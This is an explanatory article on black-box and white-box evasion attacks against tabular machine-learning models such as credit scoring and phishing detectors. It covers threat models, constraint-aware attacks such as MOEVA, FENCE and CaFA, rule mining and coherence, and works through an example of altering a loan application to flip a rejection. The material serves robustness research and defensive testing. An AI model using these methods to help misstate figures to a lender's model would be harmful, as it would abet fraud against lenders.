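# Black-box evasion attacks on tabular machine-learning models and the constraints that make them realistic

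## Tabular classifiers, evasion attacks and what an attacker can see

A tabular classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each row of a table to a class. Each row describes one case, such as a loan application, a network connection or a hospital patient, and each column holds one feature of that case. Lenders use these models to accept or refuse borrowers, and security teams use them to detect malicious traffic. An evasion attack alters a row at prediction time so that a trained model misclassifies it. In consumer credit, the attacker can be the customer. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) studies applicants who adjust the figures they report about themselves to get a loan. The European Union's AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use.

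### One loan application

The following row is invented. It has seven features.

| Feature | Value | Kind of value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $48,000 | number | the applicant reports it |
| Loan amount | $12,000 | number | the applicant chooses it |
| Term | 36 months | one of a few fixed values | the applicant chooses it |
| Interest rate | 12% a year | number | the lender sets it |
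| Monthly instalment | $398.57 | number | follows from amount, term and rate |
| Employment status | employed | category | the applicant reports it |
| Date of birth | 14 March 1988 | date | fixed |

A classifier $f$ turns the row $x$ into a score between 0 and 1, here an estimate of the probability that the applicant repays, and compares the score with a threshold. If the score is 0.43 and the lender approves applicants at 0.5 or above, the output is "reject". Real credit models use more columns. For example, *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) derives 47 input features from the 151 columns of a public dataset of loans from Lending Club, an American online lender whose records are often used in this literature.

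Suppose the rejection is correct, because this applicant would default. Write $y$ for the true class. An evasion attack starts from a row with $f(x) = y$ and looks for another row $x'$ such that

$$x' \in A(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq y.$$

$A(x)$ is the set of rows that the attacker may submit in place of $x$, and most of the difficulty with tables comes from this set. It excludes rows that break the rules of the data, such as a row with a changed date of birth, and usually also rows that are farther from $x$ than a limit called the perturbation budget. An adversarial row is one that the attack has altered and the model misclassifies. The success rate is the share of attacked rows that end up misclassified, and it can differ greatly depending on whether the tester also counts rows outside $A(x)$.

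Researchers define the evasion problem in two ways. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, look for the closest row to the original that changes the prediction, and the result is a distance for each original row. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, set a maximum distance and check whether any allowed row within it changes the prediction, so the result for each original row is a yes or a no.

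Both need a way to measure change, and three distances recur:

- $L_0$ counts the features that changed.
- $L_2$ is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change in any single feature.

Dollars and months cannot be added together, so researchers first rescale the columns, often to standard deviations. An attack that raises income by 0.3 standard deviations and lowers the loan amount by 0.4 has $L_0 = 2$, $L_2 = 0.5$ and $L_\infty = 0.4$. It also leaves the instalment inconsistent with the new loan amount, which none of the three distances measures.

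Evasion differs from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the data that the model learns from. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classifies poisoning as an attack during training and evasion as an attack on a model already in use. For example, someone who slips a thousand fake records of repaid loans into a lender's archive is poisoning the next model, while an applicant who rounds up an income is attacking the present one without changing its parameters.

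### What the attacker can see

An attacker with full ("white-box") access has the model itself, including its parameters, and often its training data. The lender's own staff, auditors and anyone attacking a published model have this kind of access. According to NIST, the main reason to study it is to test a system against the worst case.

An attacker with black-box access sees the model's outputs but not its parameters, gradients or code. With score access, each query returns a probability or confidence. Cloud services that host models for customers often work this way, and Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) assume this access in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*. With label access, each query returns only the class, which is all that most loan applicants learn. Suppose the attacker resubmits the row above with an income of $49,000. If the score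 rises from 0.43 to 0.45, the attacker learns that more income helps and roughly by how much. If both queries return only "reject", the attacker learns just that an extra $1,000 was not enough.

Papers do not always distinguish between score access and label-only access. Simonetto and colleagues describe a query scenario in which the attacker collects the model's binary output, but MOEVA, the search attack they run in that scenario, uses the model's probability to guide its search. Their results therefore apply to attackers with score access, and an attack would be harder for someone who sees only accept or reject.

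Some attackers cannot query the target but own similar data. They can train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target, prepare the altered row on it and send only the finished row. Simonetto and colleagues rank these attackers by the quality of their data, which may be the target's whole training set, part of it, or a separate set from the same distribution, such as one bank's public credit data used against another bank. They also vary whether the attacker knows the rules that tie the columns together. Combined with five levels of access to the model and data, this gives ten threat models. An attacker who knows every parameter of the model can still fail if the altered row breaks a rule that the lender's software checks before running the model.

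Every evasion attacker needs control over the input. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a survey of industry practitioners, treats access to the inputs at prediction time as required for evasion and access to the model as optional.

Defenders run these attacks on their own models to find weaknesses or produce training examples. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, point out that a defender can query without limit, while an outsider wants few queries to avoid attracting attention. In the default settings of Simonetto and colleagues, MOEVA runs for 100 generations with 100 new candidates in each, so it queries the model 10,000 times for a single row. A bank can do that overnight on its own model, but no outsider can file 10,000 loan applications. A high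 success rate in a defender's test therefore shows that adversarial rows exist within the budget, but it is much weaker evidence that an outsider would find them.

Outside attackers may not use a search algorithm at all. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. The study concerns images of web pages rather than tables, but it is one of the few that examine what real attackers do.

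### Gradients, and why trees have none to offer

Most of the well-known attacks use the gradient of the model's loss with respect to a row. The gradient has one number per feature, which gives the rate at which the loss grows as that feature increases. An attacker who has the gradient can shift all the features at once in the direction that increases the loss fastest, recompute, and repeat. Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, which a black-box attacker does not have. An attacker with score access can estimate it from many small trial changes, but this requires extra queries.

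Even with full access, an attacker gets no useful gradient from a large class of tabular models. A decision tree is a series of threshold questions ("is income below $50,000?") that leads to a leaf, which holds a number. A tree ensemble combines the numbers from many trees. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) names random forests and gradient-boosted trees as the two popular kinds. In boosted trees, a sigmoid function converts the sum of the leaf values into a class probability between 0 and 1.

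Suppose the lender's model consists of two trees. The first contributes −0.6 if income is below $50,000 and +0.2 otherwise. The second contributes +0.3 if the loan is below $15,000 and −0.5 otherwise. The row above gets −0.6 + 0.3 = −0.3, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.43. Raising the income to $49,999 leaves the score at 0.43, but raising it to $50,000 lifts the score to 0.62, and the loan is approved. The slope is zero between thresholds and undefined at them, so the gradient never indicates which way to change the row.

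This does not protect the model, because an attacker with full access can read the thresholds directly and search over combinations of leaves. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding the nearest adversarial input for a tree ensemble is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case, but they solved it in practice with an integer-programming solver. In recognising handwritten digits, their tree ensembles were the easiest to fool of the models they compared, including neural networks.

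Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, replaced the exact solver with a greedy search that changes one tree's leaf at a time. On a boosted digit classifier with 200 trees per class, the search took 0.237 seconds per input, compared with 375 seconds for the exact method, and found a change about twice the smallest possible one. Two attacks that use only the model's output labels needed changes roughly 8 and 14 times the minimum on the same model. The difference is a fair measure of how much access to a tree model's internals helps an attacker, but the exact ratios come from images and should not be applied to loans.

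Tree-based models matter here because many organisations use them. Niewzwaag and colleagues cite consistent evidence that random forests and gradient boosting beat traditional methods in credit scoring. But their own experiments cover logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer, which all have gradients. Simonetto and colleagues also test only deep networks. A lender that uses boosted trees can therefore learn little about its own model from either study.

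### How a row differs from an image

Researchers developed most of these methods on images, and several of the assumptions behind them fail on a table. Every number in an image describes the colour of a pixel, while the columns of a table can hold such different things as salary, age and marital status, to use Kireev and colleagues' example. A table row also has far fewer values than an image. An attack on a small picture of a digit can spread an invisible change over all 784 pixels, whereas the applicant controls only four of the seven columns in the loan row.

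One of those four is a category, and an attack cannot change it by a small step because no value lies halfway between "employed" and "unemployed". *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, uses this same switch to show that a distance measure can miss an important change. $L_0$ is only 1, but the application now describes a person in a different situation, whom the lender might rightly refuse. Columns also depend on each other. If the applicant asks for $13,000 on the same terms, the instalment must become $431.79, whereas neighbouring pixels are not tied by an exact rule like this.

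Few people can look at a row of figures and tell whether it has been doctored, whereas anyone can see that a slightly noisy photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Itzhakev and colleagues conclude that inspection by eye means less for tables, since only a domain expert could do it. Kireev and colleagues doubt that an attack on a table has to be inconspicuous at all. A fraudster who gets a $2,000 payment past a detector instead of a $200 one still harms the bank, even though the change is large.

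*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), however, cites work with a major bank where human operators check cases by hand and could stop an odd-looking application. Both positions can be right, depending on the deployment. An adversarial row has to look plausible to a clerk if one reads the file, but in a fully automatic system it only has to get past the software.

### From spam filters to loan applications

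Evasion attacks existed before they became associated with images. NIST traces early instances to 1988 and to two 2004 papers on fooling linear spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently showed how to find inputs that fool a model by following gradients, one of them on deep networks that classify images, and this work set off the field's growth.

Finance brought attention back to tabular data. Sarkar, Giebisch and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Classification of Financial Risk*, had no access to Lending Club's own model, so they trained a neural network on 421,095 loan applications to predict the grade from A to G that the lender had assigned. Changing each feature by an average of 1.3% was enough to make the network misclassify 95% of inputs. This result describes their stand-in network rather than Lending Club's system, and the attacked features included the applicant's FICO credit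 score, which applicants don't fill in themselves. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* does not let the attacker change 19 of its 47 Lending Club features, because the lender controls them. Sarkar and colleagues also tried a simpler attack that is more relevant to a real applicant. It used no gradients, changed only the ratio of loan to income, and also worked quite well.

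Dyrmishi and colleagues credit *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* with first drawing attention to the problem in tables, although the work on spam filters and the Lending Club study came earlier. In that paper, Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) defined imperceptibility specifically for tables. They reasoned that a loan officer checks a few important columns, such as income, and skims the rest. Their distance therefore multiplies each feature's change by a weight for its importance, and their attack, LowProFool, tends to change columns that the officer would ignore.

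The attack fooled neural networks on 86% to 97% of rows in four credit datasets. DeepFool, an attack from the image literature, succeeded on almost all rows but made larger weighted changes (0.024 against 0.014 on Lending Club). The weights came from each column's correlation with the outcome, with no input from loan officers.

LowProFool needs full access to the model, and Ballet and colleagues left black-box attacks to future work. They also dropped unordered categories from the data, so employment status would have disappeared from the loan row. Their definition requires the altered row to belong to a set of valid, coherent rows, but in their experiments they enforced this only by clipping each feature to the range between its smallest and largest values in the data. Clipping stops an instalment from turning negative but doesn't make it match the loan.

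## Valid rows and the rules they must satisfy

An altered row is valid if it satisfies every stated rule. There are four kinds of rules. Type rules specify what kind of value a column may hold, so employment status must be one of the lender's categories. Range rules set limits, so income cannot be negative. Immutability rules list the features that must keep their original values, such as date of birth. Relation rules require an exact relationship between columns, so a loan's instalment must match its amount, term and rate. Dyrmishi and colleagues group types and ranges together as structural constraints and call a row that passes every check "feasible", as many papers do.

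Checking whether an immutable feature has been changed requires more than the altered row. A date of birth of 15 March 1988 is a valid value, but it is wrong for this applicant. A researcher who has the original row can compare the two, but a lender that receives only the altered application needs an identity document or an earlier record.

Type rules get stricter when a row is prepared for a neural network. Networks take numbers, so a common step called one-hot encoding replaces a category with several columns, exactly one of which must hold a 1 while the rest hold 0. An attack that changes each column separately might break this rule by putting 0.6 in the "employed" column and 0.4 in the "unemployed" column.

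### The rules of five datasets

Few public datasets have relations between features that a researcher can write down. In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) looked for open, real-world datasets with two classes and known relations between features, and found only five. Their benchmark, TabularBench, tests neural networks on these five.

| Dataset | What a row describes | Features | Relation rules |
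|---|---|---|---|
| URL | a web address, phishing or legitimate | 63 | 14 |
| LCLD | a Lending Club loan | 28 | 9 |
| CTU | network traffic, botnet or legitimate | 756 | 360 |
| WiDS | a patient in intensive care | 186 | 31 |
| Malware | a Windows program file | 24,222 | 7 |

The phishing rules are the easiest to understand. Seven are linear inequalities, such as the rule that a hostname cannot be longer than the URL that contains it. The other seven have the form "if $a > 0$ then $b > 0$". For example, a URL that contains "http" must also contain a slash.

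In the botnet data, the attacker can change 432 of the 756 features. One group of rules caps packets at 1,500 bytes. Another allows the attacker to increase the number of connections but not reduce it.

The paper's feature and rule counts for the credit data are inconsistent. The main table lists 28 features and 9 rules, all 9 described in the accompanying text as non-linear, while the appendix lists 47 features and 10 rules, 3 of them linear. One-hot encoding probably explains the extra features, because the appendix gives the number of columns after encoding, but it doesn't explain the extra rule. For the intensive-care data, the table lists 31 rules and the appendix lists 30. Anyone comparing results on these datasets should check which version each paper used.

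According to the appendix, the range rules for the credit data set each feature's limits at its smallest and largest values in the training set. An honest applicant who earns more than anyone in that set would therefore break a rule.

The number of rules is a poor guide to how much they restrict an attacker. The malware data have only seven rules, but each involves most of the 24,222 features. The form of a rule also matters. A 60-character URL with a 20-character hostname leaves plenty of room to change either length, so the inequality between them rarely restricts the attacker. The instalment rule is an equation, so any change to the loan amount alone breaks it.

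### Turning a rule into a penalty

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* provides a small language for writing such rules. An expression can be a constant, a feature, a feature's original value, or an arithmetic combination of these. A basic rule compares two expressions or requires a feature to take one of several listed values. "And" and "or" join basic rules into longer ones. The phishing rule "if $a > 0$ then $b > 0$" becomes "$a \le 0$ or $b > 0$".

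Every rule in this language translates into a penalty that is zero when the row satisfies the rule and grows with the size of the violation.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a \le b$ | $\max(0,\ a - b)$ |
| $a < b$ | $\max(0,\ a - b + \tau)$, with $\tau$ a tiny positive number |
| $a = b$ | $\lvert a - b \rvert$ |
| $a$ is one of $v_1, \dots, v_k$ | the smallest of $\lvert a - v_1 \rvert, \dots, \lvert a - v_k \rvert$ |
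| $P$ and $Q$ | penalty of $P$ + penalty of $Q$ |
| $P$ or $Q$ | the smaller of the two penalties |

The last two rows work because the sum of two non-negative numbers is zero only when both are zero, while their minimum is zero when either is. Counts are whole numbers, so $b > 0$ means $b \ge 1$. For a URL with two occurrences of "http" and no slash, the two sides of the "or" therefore have penalties of 2 and 1. The rule's penalty is 1, because adding one slash would satisfy it.

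The instalment rule is an equation. For an amount $L$, a monthly rate $r$ and a term of $n$ months, the instalment is

$$I = L \cdot \frac{r(1+r)^n}{(1+r)^n - 1}.$$

Suppose the applicant from the first section asks for $10,000 on the same terms, 1% a month over 36 months. Then $(1.01)^{36} \approx 1.4308$ and the instalment is $332.14. If an attack cuts the loan to $9,000, the correct instalment is $298.93. If the attack leaves the instalment unchanged, the penalty is $\lvert 332.14 - 298.93 \rvert = 33.21$. Lowering the instalment to $315 would reduce the penalty to 16.07, so the penalty shows whether a search is getting closer to a valid row. A yes-or-no check would reject both versions without showing which is closer.

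The exact instalment on $10,000 is $332.1431, but lenders round to the cent, so a genuine row gets a penalty of about 0.003 and the rule needs a tolerance of about a cent. Penalties are also in the units of their columns, so researchers have to rescale or weight them before adding them up. For example, if the lender offers terms of 36 and 60 months, a term of 41 months has a penalty of 5, which looks minor beside a penalty of 33.21 only because the first is in months and the second is in dollars.

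### Keeping a row valid during an attack

The simplest way to enforce the rules is to repair each column separately. Suppose an attack on the $10,000 application proposes a loan of $8,999.60, a term of 35.2 months and a date of birth two days later. Masking restores the date of birth. Rounding changes the loan to $9,000 and the term to 36 months. Clipping changes nothing, because every value is within its range. The row now satisfies the rules on type, range and immutability, but the instalment is still $332.14, the amount for the original $10,000 loan.

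Such repairs can also undo the attack. If the prediction changed only because of the odd term of 35.2 months, rounding to 36 restores the original prediction. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes repairs during the attack. It mines rules from data, attacks a neural network to which it has full access, and then fixes the remaining violations. Its attack stage, TabPGD, follows the gradient with a step scaled to the range of each column. After every step, it rounds the whole-number columns and clips each value to its range and to the budget. For a category, it adds up the gradients from all steps so far and picks the option with the largest total, so the row always holds one complete category. It stops as soon as the network misclassifies the repaired row.

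Where a relation between columns has a formula, an attack can recompute the dependent column. Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, sort related features into families whose members must change together, and choose one representative for each family. Their attack also uses a neural network's gradient, and it repeats these steps:

1. Pick the mutable feature with the largest gradient.
2. If the feature stands alone, change it and pull the row back within the budget.
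3. If it belongs to a family, change the representative and recompute the other members.
4. If the new row exceeds the budget, halve the change and recompute.
5. Stop when the network outputs the class that the attacker wants.

In the loan row, the amount is the natural representative. The attack cuts it to $9,000 and sets the instalment to $298.93 before the row reaches the model. This keeps the penalty within rounding error, but the attacker can no longer choose the amount and instalment independently.

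Chernikova and Oprea wrote update functions for several kinds of relation, including ratios, fixed sums, and the minimum, average and maximum of a set of events. On the botnet data, their attack succeeded on 99% of the malicious rows at an $L_2$ distance of 16. One successful attack added 12 connections. In the log, an added connection has 87 packets of 1,292 bytes, below the 1,500-byte cap.

The method requires someone to define the families, their representatives and the update functions by hand for each application. It also needs a known formula and a sensible order of computation. But the recomputation uses no gradients, so a black-box attack could include it and choose the features to change in some other way.

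Penalties need less preparation, because a tester only has to write the rules down. The attack adds the penalties to its objective, and the search may pass through invalid rows on the way to a valid one. However, the final row is not guaranteed to satisfy the rules. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* uses penalties in CPGD, which follows the gradient, and in MOEVA, a genetic search. According to *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, CPGD has a low success rate because it has difficulty meeting the rules and causing a misclassification at the same time.

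Part of the difficulty is the weight on each penalty. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), which looks for one change that works on many rows at once, uses a method called the augmented Lagrangian and gives each rule its own weight. A simple case shows why this can help. Suppose that each dollar by which the instalment violates its rule gains the attacker $g$ units, and that the attack charges a squared penalty with weight $\rho$. For a violation $v$ it minimises

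$$-gv + \tfrac{\rho}{2}v^2,$$

and the best choice is $v = g/\rho$. This is never zero, however large the weight, so the attack always settles on a slightly invalid row. The augmented Lagrangian adds a term $\lambda v$ and increases $\lambda$ by $\rho v$ after each round. Starting from $\lambda = 0$, one update gives $\lambda = g$, which cancels the attacker's gain, and the best violation becomes zero. Real models are not this simple, so real attacks need many rounds and may still fail.

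Penalties have another drawback for an outside attacker. A search guided by scores needs a score for every candidate row, including the invalid ones, but a system that checks its input before running the model would return no score for those and might raise an alarm.

A solver can repair the row after the attack instead. CaFA uses Z3, a general program for finding values that satisfy a set of logical conditions:

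1. Check the altered row against all the rules, and continue only if it breaks some.
2. Rank the features by how tightly the rules constrain them, with the least constrained first.
3. Free some features, starting from the top of that ranking, and fix the rest at their altered values.
4. Ask Z3 for values of the freed features that satisfy every rule and stay within set bounds.
5. Use binary search to find the smallest number of freed features that works, up to half of them.

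The solver has no access to the model, so its repair can undo the attack. For example, an attacker lowers a loan from $10,000 to $9,000 but leaves the instalment at $332.14. If the solver can change only the instalment, it sets it to $298.93 and preserves the attacker's change. If it can change only the loan amount, it sets it back to $10,000, which restores the original application. Both repairs are valid, and each changes one feature.

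The evidence on solvers is mixed. In the tests of *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, a standard gradient attack followed by a solver failed where a search with penalties succeeded. But in Ben-Tov and colleagues' tests on three datasets, CaFA, which uses a solver, produced more rows that were both valid and misclassified than CPGD or the genetic search. This may be because CaFA runs TabPGD before the solver, and TabPGD leaves fewer violations to repair. The rules also differed, since CaFA's were mined from data and contained no exact formula like the one for the instalment. CaFA had full access to the network, while the genetic search had access only to its scores, so the comparison doesn't show that a black-box attacker should prefer a solver.

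In *Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees*, Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud (2025) propose TCGE, an add-on for existing attacks. It applies the largest change that breaks no rule, so the attack never has to trade validity against misclassification. It handles linear and non-linear relations, and they tested it in four domains with both white-box and black-box attacks. They report that it adds little running time and beats a specialised attack for tables. They also claim that the rows it produces are guaranteed to be valid and to evade the model. The validity guarantee is plausible for the listed rules, but evasion cannot be guaranteed for every model, because a robust model may classify every allowed row correctly.

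### Mining rules from data

All these methods need a list of rules, and for most tables nobody has written one. CaFA mines its rules from the training data in the form of denial constraints, which come from database research. A denial constraint is a set of conditions that no pair of rows may meet at once. For the loan data, one could be

$$\neg(\text{rate} = \text{rate}' \,\wedge\, \text{term} = \text{term}' \,\wedge\, \text{amount} < \text{amount}' \,\wedge\, \text{instalment} > \text{instalment}').$$

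In words, if two loans have the same rate and term, the smaller one cannot have the larger instalment. Suppose the data contain a genuine loan of $9,500 on our applicant's terms, with an instalment of $315.54. The altered row, with a loan of $9,000 and an instalment of $332.14, breaks the constraint. A row with a $9,000 loan and a $310 instalment passes, although the correct instalment is $298.93. To keep the mining fast, Ben-Tov and colleagues compare each column only with the same column in the other row. Their rules can therefore bound the instalment through comparisons like this one but cannot express the formula for it.

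The mining program, FastADC, accepts a rule even if up to 1% of the training data violates it, so that one malformed record cannot eliminate a useful rule. Ben-Tov and colleagues then rank the rules by brevity, how much of the data supports them and how often the data violates them. Checking an altered row against every training row for every rule would take too long, so in their main setting they keep the 5,000 best rules and pair each with a single genuine row for comparison.

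A set of mined rules is complete if every row that can occur satisfies it, and sound if only those rows satisfy it. An incomplete set rejects some valid rows, and an unsound set accepts some impossible ones.

Nobody has a list of $X$, so Ben-Tov and colleagues estimate soundness and completeness. They estimate completeness as the share of held-out genuine rows that satisfy all the mined rules. To estimate soundness, they use a few hand-derived "golden" rules. They take a genuine row that passes the mined rules, randomly change a value so that the row breaks a golden rule, and check whether the mined rules now reject it. The results below are for a dataset of bank customers. Earlier attacks on tabular models had mined rules with Valiant's algorithm, an older learning method.

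| Rule set | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, main setting | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, largest set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The largest set of rules caught every planted error but rejected six out of seven genuine customers. The main setting had the best balance, measured by the harmonic mean of the percentage of errors caught and the percentage of genuine customers accepted.

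The soundness figures are based on only four golden rules, two of which concern the same pair of columns (a customer whom the bank has not contacted before has no earlier campaign outcome). Another requires every student to be single and at most 35 years old. That holds for 99.8% of the rows, but a married 40-year-old student is possible. A soundness of 75.1% therefore means that the mined rules usually catch violations of these four rules, and it may not carry over to relations the four rules don't cover.

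### Unknown, mistaken and missing rules

An outside attacker may not know the rules. How much this matters depends on who fills in the dependent columns. If the lender's software computes the instalment, the applicant cannot get it wrong, but the model then receives a different row from the one the applicant planned, and the attack may fail. If the attacker supplies every column, the row may break a rule the attacker doesn't know and be detected. Simonetto and colleagues describe both situations: the system adds some features internally, and a monitor quarantines any input that breaks a relation.

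Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the effect of this ignorance by running attacks with and without access to the mined relations. On a phishing dataset, with relations mined by Valiant's algorithm, CaFA produced valid and misclassified rows in 87.6% of cases with access and 77.7% without. The success rate of a standard gradient attack dropped from 67.1% to 3.3%. CaFA followed the type and range rules in both runs, and it changed few columns, which leaves fewer chances to break a relation by accident. Hiding the relations therefore offers little protection against an attacker who follows the other rules and changes few columns. The mined relations were loose, however, and stricter ones might have widened the gap between CaFA's two results.

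Mined rules also reject some genuine rows. With the main setting, 4.6% of genuine rows in the phishing data failed at least one rule, as did 11.7% in the bank data and 15.3% in a dataset on adults' incomes. A lender that used such rules as a filter would turn away a noticeable share of honest customers. In a robustness test, they discard altered rows that a real attacker could have used, which makes the model look safer than it is. Rules that are too loose let impossible rows count as successful attacks, which makes the model look less safe than it is.

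The choice of rules can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Against the same model on the bank data, CaFA's success rate, counting only valid rows, was about 78% under a weak rule set and about 30% under a much better one, so neither figure means much without its rule set. Part of this drop may be genuine, since better rules remove more impossible rows. An earlier study by Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that such rules make models considerably more robust, because their attacks reached at most 60% on the phishing data. CaFA reached 87.6% under the same kind of rules, which suggests that part of this apparent robustness was due to weak attacks.

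Many mined rules only describe what is common. A married 40-year-old student is unusual but possible, whereas a hostname cannot be longer than the URL that contains it. Validity therefore covers only exact rules, and the next section discusses statistical patterns as part of coherence.

Finally, a row can satisfy every stated rule and still not be realisable. A row is realisable if a real object or action, such as a web page or a payment, could produce it. Ben-Tov and colleagues give the example of a web page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites. Each percentage is within its range, but no page can have both. Chernikova and Oprea include realisability in their definition of a feasible row, which requires that some raw data exist from which the feature-extraction step would compute exactly that row. For the botnet data, they could write the extra connections out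 as log entries. In a second application, which classified internet domains, they had only the extracted features of a company's web traffic. They could keep the arithmetic consistent, for example by making the shares of different content types add up to 1, but they could not turn the result back into traffic.

If the rules are complete, every realisable row is valid. Every valid row is realisable only if the rules are sound, which even careful rules rarely are. To check this gap, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 phishing pages from a public archive, ran several attacks on the pages' features, and tried to edit each page by hand to match the altered row. At best, they got six of the 11 pages to evade their own neural network. For one of these pages, matching the altered row meant making the URL one character longer with one digit fewer, and adding an e-mail function to the page's code. The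 edited page looked the same and still worked.

The mined rules did not help in this test, though its eleven pages are too few to rank the methods. Attacks that changed as few features as possible did just as well without the rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the rules captured coarse relations, such as a URL having at least as many characters as digits, but missed finer ones between the shares of different kinds of links. When the solver adjusted a row to satisfy the mined rules, it sometimes broke one of these missing relations, making the page impossible to build.

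## Coherence, distance, cost and the true label

A row is coherent if its values fit together as they do in genuine rows, whether or not an exact rule links them. Most relations between columns have no such rule. For example, no rule stops someone who earns $18,000 a year from asking a lender for $35,000. Both figures are common, but few genuine applications combine them. Dyrmishi and colleagues call much the same property plausibility. Of the 53 studies they reviewed, 44 considered whether altered rows obey the rules of the data, but only 11 considered plausibility.

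Papers often merge coherence with three other questions: how far the altered row is from the original, what the change costs the attacker, and whether the original label is still correct. The applicant from the first section, who would default on a $12,000 loan, can serve as an example.

| Change to the application | Do the values fit together? | Is the row close to the original? | What does the change cost? | Would the applicant still default? |
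|---|---|---|---|---|
| States an income of $50,000 without earning it | yes | yes | almost nothing, unless the lender wants proof | yes |
| States an income of $480,000 without earning it | no, few such earners borrow $12,000 at 12% | no | almost nothing, unless the lender wants proof | yes |
| Asks for $4,000, with the correct instalment of $132.86 | yes | no | the other $8,000 of the loan | perhaps not |
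| Takes a second job and earns $60,000 | yes | fairly | many hours of work | perhaps not |

Only the $50,000 claim matches the usual picture of an adversarial row, a small change that fools the model and that nobody notices.

### Predicting one feature from the others

Itzhakev and colleagues use regression, a method for predicting a number, to keep rows coherent. They use domain knowledge to list the dependent features, whose values follow from those of others. For each dependent feature, they train a regression model on genuine rows to predict it from all the other features. Whenever the attack has changed a row, it runs four steps:

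1. Clip every feature to its minimum and maximum.
2. Impose the allowed values, such as 0 or 1 for a yes-or-no feature.
3. Restore the immutable features.
4. Overwrite each dependent feature with the prediction of its regression model.

The correction has to come after the immutable features are restored, because otherwise the regression would use values that are later replaced. It also happens inside the attack's loop, so the search continues from the corrected row. Itzhakev and colleagues apply the correction to four features of an intensive-care dataset: the highest and lowest mean blood pressure on the first day, the diagnosis code and the affected body system. No later step checks the corrected values. The body system is a category stored as a number, but a regression can return 3.4, which lies between two categories. The correction can also put the lowest blood pressure above the highest,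 because a separate model predicts each.

When a feature is defined by an exact formula, an attack must recompute it from that formula, because even a good regression estimate can make the row inconsistent. Body-mass index, for example, is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so a patient of 80 kg and 1.80 m has an index of 24.7. If an attack lowers the weight to 70 kg, the index must become 21.6. If a regression model estimates 22.1 instead, that index corresponds to a weight of 71.6 kg at the same height, and any software that recomputes the index will detect the mismatch. Itzhakev and colleagues use body-mass index to introduce the problem of dependent features, but they class it as a well-defined dependency and train no regression model for it.

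Regression suits looser relations better, though it has a weakness there too. A model trained to minimise squared error learns the conditional average,

$$\hat{x}_j = \mathbb{E}[\,x_j \mid x_{-j}\,],$$

where $x_j$ is the dependent feature and $x_{-j}$ stands for all the others. Genuine values scatter around this average. Say that patients who agree on every other feature have a highest blood pressure of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 12. About a third of them will then be below 88 or above 112, while the correction gives every one of them exactly 100. One such row looks ordinary, but a few hundred of them would look suspiciously regular.

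The correction also overwrites values that were fine. A patient with a genuine reading of 120 gets 100 as soon as the attack touches anything at all, and if the model relies on blood pressure, this jump could flip the prediction by itself. A gentler version would shift the original value by the difference between two predictions, one for the altered row and one for the original:

$$x'_j = x_j + \hat{x}_j(x'_{-j}) - \hat{x}_j(x_{-j}).$$

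This keeps the patient's own deviation from the average, and it leaves an unaltered row alone.

The regression predicts an average, which sometimes matches no real applicant. If half of the applicants with a given income own their homes and pay no rent, and the other half pay $1,200 a month, the regression predicts $600. Adding a column for home ownership would fix this, but an attacker may not have that column. Itzhakev and colleagues give the example of an employee's performance rating, which depends on completed projects, peer feedback, client satisfaction and overtime. An attacker who sees only some of these can predict only an average over the rest. Some relations also hold only in part of the data. In Itzhakev and colleagues' loan example, a high credit score strongly predicts approval, but when the score is low, the decision depends on income or debt. A flexible regression model can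 learn such a relation, but a single correlation coefficient cannot express it.

It is unclear how much the correction helps, because Itzhakev and colleagues do not compare attacks with and without it. They use it on only one of their three datasets, for four of 74 features. Several attacks did produce fewer anomalous rows on that dataset than on the others, but the paper attributes this to the small number of features that an attack could change. The paper also states that a query attack requires only the original row, but the correction relies on regression models, which the researchers train on the same data as the attacker's surrogate model (62,848 records for intensive care). An outsider without such records could not make the correction.

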